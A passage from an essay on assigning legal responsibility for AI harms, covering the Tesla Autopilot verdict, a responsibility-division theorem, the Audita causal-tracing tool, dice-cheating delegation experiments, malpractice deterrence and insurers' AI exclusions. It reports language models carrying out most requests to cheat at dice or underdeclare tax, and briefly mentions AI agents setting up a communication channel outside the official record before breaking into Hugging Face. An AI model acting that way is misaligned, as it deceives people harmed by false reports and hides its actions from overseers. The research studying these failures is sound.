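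Tesla's percentage share matters less because punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of its total bill of about $243 million. Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would be about $128 million if only Tesla's share counts and $387 million if the whole $129 million does.

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, 2026). Tesla's appeal is still pending. On 9 July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, urged the appeals court to throw out the verdict (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026).

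The jury reached 33 per cent by comparing how badly McGee and Tesla had behaved, not by measuring how much of the harm each had caused. If McGee had watched the road, there would have been no crash, and on the victims' case a safer Autopilot would also have prevented it, so removing either cause would have prevented all of the harm. Comparing their conduct is a matter of judgement, and another jury might reasonably have chosen 20 or 50 per cent.

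Hilbert accepts this and would set shares by a rule based on how much each party's decisions shaped the output, without calculating exact probabilities. Where nobody can separate the contributions, he would use joint and several liability. For long supply chains, he suggests copying Superfund, the American law on cleaning up toxic waste, which he describes as making each polluter liable for its share unless it can show otherwise. Courts are usually stricter, and a polluter can owe the whole cost unless it proves that the harm can reasonably be divided.

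He also points to pooled schemes that avoid the question. Nuclear operators all pay into shared insurance, and about 60 per cent of awards from the American vaccine fund come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury.

### A theorem about shares

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that beyond a certain point no fair division can exist. They prove that four requirements conflict in some groups of people and AI agents:

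- Only those who causally affected an outcome may bear responsibility for it.
- Nobody's share may exceed the probability with which they could have foreseen that type of outcome.
- At least one share must be larger than some minimum.
- The shares must add up to 1.

The theorem applies when people and AI agents influence one another in a loop, as when a trader adjusts two trading agents and then responds to what they do. It assumes that each agent mixes behaviour its supervisor would choose with behaviour of its own, that the loop settles into a single stable pattern, and that the people and agents who affect an outcome are the same ones who can foresee it to some degree.

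For each AI agent, Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how often it acts without human approval, and the other how independent its beliefs are of its supervisor's. Call the lowest result in the loop Λ. They show that nobody in the loop can foresee certain joint outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. With n members in the smallest loop, the shares can therefore add up to 1 only if

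n × (1 − Λ) ≥ 1

In a loop of three, responsibility cannot be fully divided among the members if Λ is above 2/3. For example, if Λ is 0.7, each member can bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility, which leaves at least a tenth unassigned.

None of the three worked examples crosses the limit. The hospital has a Λ of 0.175 and the trading firm 0.621, while the government office has no loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga have to imagine more autonomous trading agents to produce a case above the limit. They also tested 3,000 randomly generated systems, but they acknowledge that this checks only whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes real organisations.

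Real institutions do not need all four requirements, and the limit on foresight is the least plausible of them. If a drunk driver has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone on the way home, and does, this rule would assign the driver at most 0.01 per cent of the responsibility. Yet the law can hold the driver fully responsible, because the kind of harm was foreseeable. The requirements would conflict in almost any unlikely accident, with or without AI. The proof that a fair division exists below the limit avoids this problem only by assuming that the members' chances of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 1.

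The model also leaves out the people courts would probably look at first. Only members of the loop can causally affect the outcomes in the proof. A developer who trained the agents and then left them alone is outside the loop, so the developer's share is zero, while the agents may bear part of the responsibility even though they cannot pay. Shares also do not have to add up to 1, because an accident may be nobody's fault, and under joint and several liability two companies can each owe the full amount.

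Tibebu and Shemtaga say that the impossibility no longer holds if responsibility requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome. Their theorem is a good argument against basing each participant's share on what that participant could predict, but few courts do this.

### Tracing causes by running events again

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose software that traces causes without trying to divide liability. It works in four steps:

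1. Every agent signs its messages, lists the earlier messages it acted on and says what effect it intends. A sealed record makes later changes detectable.
2. After an accident, the software discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome.
3. It reruns the events without each remaining command, or with an action that someone failed to take, to see whether the harm still happens.
4. It checks whether each participant broke a duty that the operator had registered in advance.

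Each participant receives a degree of responsibility between 0 and 1. If two robots each send a command that would have been enough to cause the accident, both get ½. If changing either party's conduct alone would have prevented the accident, both get 1. McGee and Tesla might therefore each get 1, which would not help a jury divide $129 million. Du and Chen say that these degrees are not shares of legal liability. Audita also drops one of the theorem's requirements by letting the degrees add up to more or less than 1.

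Du and Chen compared Audita with the usual method of having a language model read the log and name a culprit. An error of 0 is a perfect score.

| Test | Audita | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Error on failures by AI agents solving maths problems | 0.159 to 0.170 | 0.589 |
| Average error on simulated robot accidents | 0.000 | 0.303 to 0.343 |
| Blamed someone for an accident that was nobody's fault | Never | Every time |
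| Found the right agent in old logs that cannot be rerun | 41% | 41% to 51% |

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because Du and Chen worked out the correct answers using the same theory of causation that Audita uses. The language model, Qwen2.5-72B, dates from 2024, and a current one might do better. But its results on the accidents without a culprit are a useful warning, because it named somebody every time even though its instructions allowed it to answer "none".

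The last row shows how much depends on rerunning the events exactly, which companies often cannot do with models they rent online. Audita also misses communication outside the official record. When Du and Chen moved 31 per cent of the agents' coordination outside that record, the results left out about 0.16 of the responsibility, though the software did not blame innocent participants instead. OpenAI's agents set up a channel of this kind before they broke into Hugging Face.

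Audita also cannot establish what people ought to have done. When Du and Chen changed the registered duties but not the facts, the finding on who was culpable changed in 69.8 per cent of cases. In Tempe, too, investigators could trace the events closely, and most of the disagreement is about what Uber and Vasquez owed to people crossing the road.

### Measuring how often tracing fails

Nobody knows how often investigators fail to trace a harm to its cause. Well-known cases are a poor guide, because the NTSB has unusual powers and many claims against Tesla were dismissed or settled before trial. Du and Chen cite a benchmark of 184 recorded failures by AI agents, on which the best published method identified the agent responsible 53.5 per cent of the time and the step responsible only 14.2 per cent. Those figures are for older language models reading logs, not for experienced investigators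 with access to the system.

An independent body could get a better answer by taking a random sample of, say, 200 serious incidents, including those that never reached a court. One team would have the developer's records and could rerun the system, while another would have only what an injured person could normally obtain. Each team would name a decision that could have prevented the harm, and the investigators would test it by rerunning the events.

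Suppose that, out of 200 incidents, the team with full access explained 170 and the other team explained 50. Missing records would then account for 120 of the second team's failures to explain an incident, and courts could reduce that number by ordering disclosure or shifting the burden of proof. Only 30 incidents would remain unexplained even with full access. If the team with full access explained only 60, the systems themselves would be the main obstacle, and handing over more records would help much less.

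Researchers could separately test how consistently juries divide responsibility by giving the same case file to 20 mock juries and comparing the percentages. If the juries put a company's share between 28 and 38 per cent, a figure like Tesla's 33 per cent would be reasonably reliable. If their answers ranged from 5 to 80 per cent, a fixed rule for dividing the cost would be fairer than leaving it to whichever jury heard the case.

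## Whether assigning responsibility changes behaviour

A payment from Tesla would compensate Dillon Angulo for his crash, and it might prevent other crashes if companies that expect to pay for accidents take more care. If they don't, the only reasons left for liability are compensation and fairness. Those are good reasons, but a public fund can also compensate people, usually without the cost of a lawsuit.

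### Cheating at dice through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested how honest people are when a machine acts for them. They ran 13 experiments, with more than 8,000 participants according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. In the basic task, participants saw ten die rolls and earned one US cent for every point they reported. The rolls totalled 35, so an honest report paid 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes paid 60.

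Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple program do it, and gave it rules, training data or a goal.

| Who reported the rolls | What counted as honest | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Every report matched the roll | About 95% |
| A program following rules, with a number to report for each possible roll | Every number matched the roll | About 75% |
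| A program trained on one of three sets of example reports | Choosing the accurate set | About 50% |
| A program with a goal, set on a seven-step dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | Choosing "maximize accuracy" | 12–16% |

The first experiment had 597 participants, and those assigned to a program had to use it. In the second, which had 801, they could report the rolls themselves instead, and about half did. Those who used the program were about as honest as those who used it in the first experiment.

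The figure for goals needs careful interpretation because only one of the seven dial settings counted as honest, so people who turned the dial at random would have looked honest about 14 per cent of the time. But if the cheats had chosen at random, one in six would have picked maximum profit, and between a third and a half did. The main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into categories. The effect is real, although the design of the dial probably exaggerates the drop from 50 per cent.

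A participant who gives the program rules can cheat only by writing down that a roll of one should become a six. A participant who turns a dial towards profit doesn't have to write this, because the program works out which rolls to change. People therefore use vague goals to get behaviour they would not ask for outright, which is worrying for systems that run on objectives.

### Machines that do as they are told

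In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary English, once for a language model and once for a person. In a dice task, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for machines and those for people. In a tax game, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, with a 35 per cent tax going to the Red Cross. They asked machines to declare slightly less of their income (82.9 per cent) than they asked people to declare (85.0 per cent).

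The bigger difference was in whether agents obeyed. Most human agents did not carry out requests to cheat as much as possible, even though they could earn a bonus for doing what the writer wanted.

| Requests for full cheating carried out | Human agents | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Dice | 42% | 93% |
| Tax | 26% | 61% |

Köbis and colleagues then tested warnings on four models. Without a warning, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 per cent of requests to cheat fully at dice, and Llama 3.3 with 79 per cent. After a general reminder about fairness, GPT-4 usually refused, but the other three usually still cheated. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls worked best, provided it came at the end of the user's message. A user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add such a ban, and a developer can hardly write one for every task. All four models are now old, and current ones may refuse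 more often.

These experiments do not show whether liability makes people careful, because nobody in them faced a fine or a lawsuit. The participants were also anonymous individuals playing for small bonuses, not managers with a product to sell. But the results add to the case against Hilbert's proposal to grade responsibility by how specific someone's intention was, because many people would presumably choose the dial if it reduced their share of the blame.

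### What happened when doctors faced less liability

There is very little direct evidence on AI companies. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* describes an experiment that varies the liability rules, but its participants are mock jurors, not developers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which extra liability encourages spending on safety by making accidents more expensive, but also reduces profits, which leaves companies with less to spend. The model alone cannot show which effect is larger in practice.

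Medicine has much better data, because American states changed their malpractice laws at different times. Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped the damages that patients could recover for losses such as pain and suffering. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that caps were associated with more preventable injuries in hospitals. In a Jotwell review of an earlier version, law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom gives the increase as 10 to 15 per cent compared with 26 states without new caps. Deaths did not noticeably rise.

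Most other studies have found less. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies. Of the 20 that looked at deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link with liability and five found limited evidence of one. An accompanying editorial, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), objects that combining studies of legal changes with studies of other things, such as insurance premiums, may have hidden real effects. It adds that doctors tend to know the law poorly, so they may not react when it changes.

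*How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) assessed more than 100 findings and concluded that caps generally did not harm patients. A hospital association funded the work, and hospitals benefit from caps, but Mello and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. One study it covers examined a setting with almost no liability. Active-duty patients on American military bases could not sue for malpractice, and their doctors ordered fewer diagnostic procedures. A companion study of births found no detectable harm from this immunity.

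The standard of care may matter more than the size of the payment. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, found signs that treatment improved after states began to expect better clinical practice from doctors. Courtemanche and Garuccio note that the improvement appeared in areas where care had been poor. AI developers have few agreed standards of this kind, so courts cannot yet hold developers to them in the same way.

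### How far the medical evidence transfers

Engstrom explains why medicine is a weak test of deterrence. Only about 2 per cent of negligently injured patients sue, and one in six valid claims gets nothing. If a careless mistake costs a patient $1 million, the average payment is therefore at most

$1,000,000 × 0.02 × 5/6 ≈ $16,700

An insurer normally pays even that, and a doctor's record of claims seldom affects the premium. Doctors also have strong professional reasons to avoid hurting people, regardless of the law.

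A large developer might respond more to liability than a doctor does, because one design decision can affect millions of people, who can sue together, and the company employs staff to calculate such risks. But a patient usually knows that an operation went badly, while the supermarket worker may never learn that the bank's model refused her for a poor reason. If most victims never claim, the medical evidence gives little reason to expect higher damages alone to make AI much safer.

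Studies of other accidents are also inconclusive. Engstrom reports that some researchers found more road deaths after New Zealand and Quebec replaced lawsuits with no-fault compensation, but studies of American states found no effect. Rubin and Shepherd examined accidental deaths, excluding motor accidents, in American states from 1981 to 2000. They associated limits on liability with about 24,000 fewer deaths overall, and limits on product liability were among those associated with a decrease. One possible reason is that lower liability costs made medicines and safety equipment cheaper. The study shows only an association, but liability could similarly lead to more accidents if it kept an AI system that prevents them off the market.

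### Insurers begin to exclude AI

Most discussions of deterrence assume that an insurer will pay for at least some of the harm. In 2026, many American insurers began to reconsider this. General liability policies, which businesses buy to cover claims for injuries and damaged property, often use standard wording from ISO, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three optional ISO clauses for harm "arising out of" generative AI, the kind that produces text or images:

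- The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
- A second removes only personal and advertising injury.
- The third removes bodily injury and property damage from the part of a policy that covers a company's products and completed work.

Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, told Jergler that more and more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use these clauses. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by August there were 2,369 records of generative-AI exclusions in force and no state-approved product to replace the lost cover. In November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions had also spread to professional liability policies, which cover mistakes in a company's services.

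Many other policies do not mention AI, which could lead to disputed claims, according to a think-tank report covered by Rosanes (2026) in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*. Some British insurers have started to promise cover explicitly, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*, while American insurers still focus on exclusions.

Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects exclusions to cause disputes of their own. Suppose an employee asks a chatbot to draft a safety leaflet and then rewrites half of it. If a customer follows the leaflet and gets hurt, the insurer and the company may disagree about whether the injury arose out of AI.

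The exclusions weaken the argument that liability spreads losses. Suppose 2,000 travel agencies use chatbots, and each year one chatbot tells a customer that a closed mountain path is open, and the customer suffers injuries costing $1.5 million. If every agency's insurance covers such losses, each agency pays about $750 a year plus a share of the insurer's costs. If every policy excludes AI, one agency owes the full $1.5 million and the others pay nothing. If that agency has only $200,000, the customer bears the other $1.3 million.

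A company as large as Google can spread the loss from an unintended output across its customers through its prices, but small deployers cannot, so strict liability would protect their customers much less than its supporters suggest. *Acting with AI* (2026) recommends strict liability, compulsory insurance or no-fault funds for cases where the liable party cannot pay. In those cases, strict liability alone would not help the customer, and compulsory insurance works only if insurers are willing to sell it.

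Losing insurance could make some companies more careful, since a business that pays its own losses has more reason to check its chatbot than one that pays a flat premium. But insurers can promote safety by inspecting customers and charging careless ones more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that how far insurers regulate their customers in this way depends on how much liability the law imposes. An insurer that excludes AI losses from its policies doesn't have to pay for them, so it lacks that reason to inspect its customers' AI.

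### Whether liability discourages testing and disclosure

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites research finding that developers can usually prevent harm more cheaply than anyone else. Critics of heavy liability worry that it will discourage developers from looking for problems, because a bad test result can become evidence against them.

Whether assigning responsibility changes behaviour depends on the rule. Suppose a developer can spend $50,000 on a test for a flaw that has a 10 per cent chance of existing. The test always finds the flaw, and the repair costs $200,000. An unrepaired flaw causes $10 million of harm. Testing, with repair when needed, costs $70,000 on average and prevents an average of $1 million of harm.

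| What the developer must pay for | Average cost without the test | Average cost with the test | Cheaper to test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only harm from flaws it knew about | $0 | $70,000 | No |
| Harm from flaws that reasonable testing would have found | $1 million | $70,000 | Yes |
| All harm | $1 million | $70,000 | Yes |
| All harm, but only 2 per cent of the losses lead to claims | $20,000 | $70,000 | No |

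As the critics argue, rules that make a developer liable only if it actually knew of the risk reward ignorance. Negligence and strict liability both give the developer a reason to test, as long as enough victims make claims. In the last row, the developer skips the test because it expects to pay for little of the harm, and heavier liability would give it more reason to test.

Disclosure is harder to encourage. If a flaw has already caused $10 million of harm and claims cover 2 per cent of it, the developer pays $200,000. If publishing the flaw raises that share to 50 per cent, it pays $5 million. Strict liability does not remove this incentive to stay silent, and higher damages strengthen it. Engstrom notes that many experts believe malpractice suits discourage doctors from admitting mistakes. *Acting with AI* warns of a similar conflict of interest, because the company most likely to be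 liable often controls the logs.

One reply is to make reporting compulsory and to presume the worst of companies that do not keep records. Another is to limit how claimants may use the reports. American law keeps the NTSB's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, although victims can still use the facts its investigators collect. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes much further, proposing to shield developers that join a private oversight scheme from tort claims over users' misuse of their models, though not over the developers' own use. Victims would give up a lot for openness under that proposal, so compulsory reporting should come first.

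### A trial with real companies

Researchers could test deterrence with businesses that rent AI systems, which far outnumber developers. Suppose 1,440 small companies use the same customer-service agent, and researchers randomly divide them into two equal groups. In one group, the developer pays for all losses the agent causes customers. In the other, each company pays the first $20,000 of every loss and the developer pays the rest. Customers receive full compensation in both groups.

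The researchers would record what precautions each company takes. They would also have people pose as customers and count serious mistakes, because companies that face liability might report fewer of their own mistakes. If 10 per cent of the companies without liability made a serious mistake and liability cut this to 6 per cent, a trial of this size would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Half of each group, again chosen at random, could be required to publish their incidents, which would show whether liability makes companies hide them.

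A cheaper experiment could add penalties to the dice task and let people choose between rules and the dial. One group would lose its earnings if an audit found any false report. The other would lose its earnings only for false reports it had explicitly requested. If the second group used the dial to cheat much more often, that would be good evidence that excusing vague instructions changes behaviour.

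Neither experiment would cover the few companies that train the largest models. The EU's new product rules offer a way to study them, because the rules cover injuries but not purely financial losses. With access to developers' records from before and after the rules start to apply on 9 December 2026, researchers could see whether testing for errors that could injure people grew faster than testing for errors that could only cost them money.
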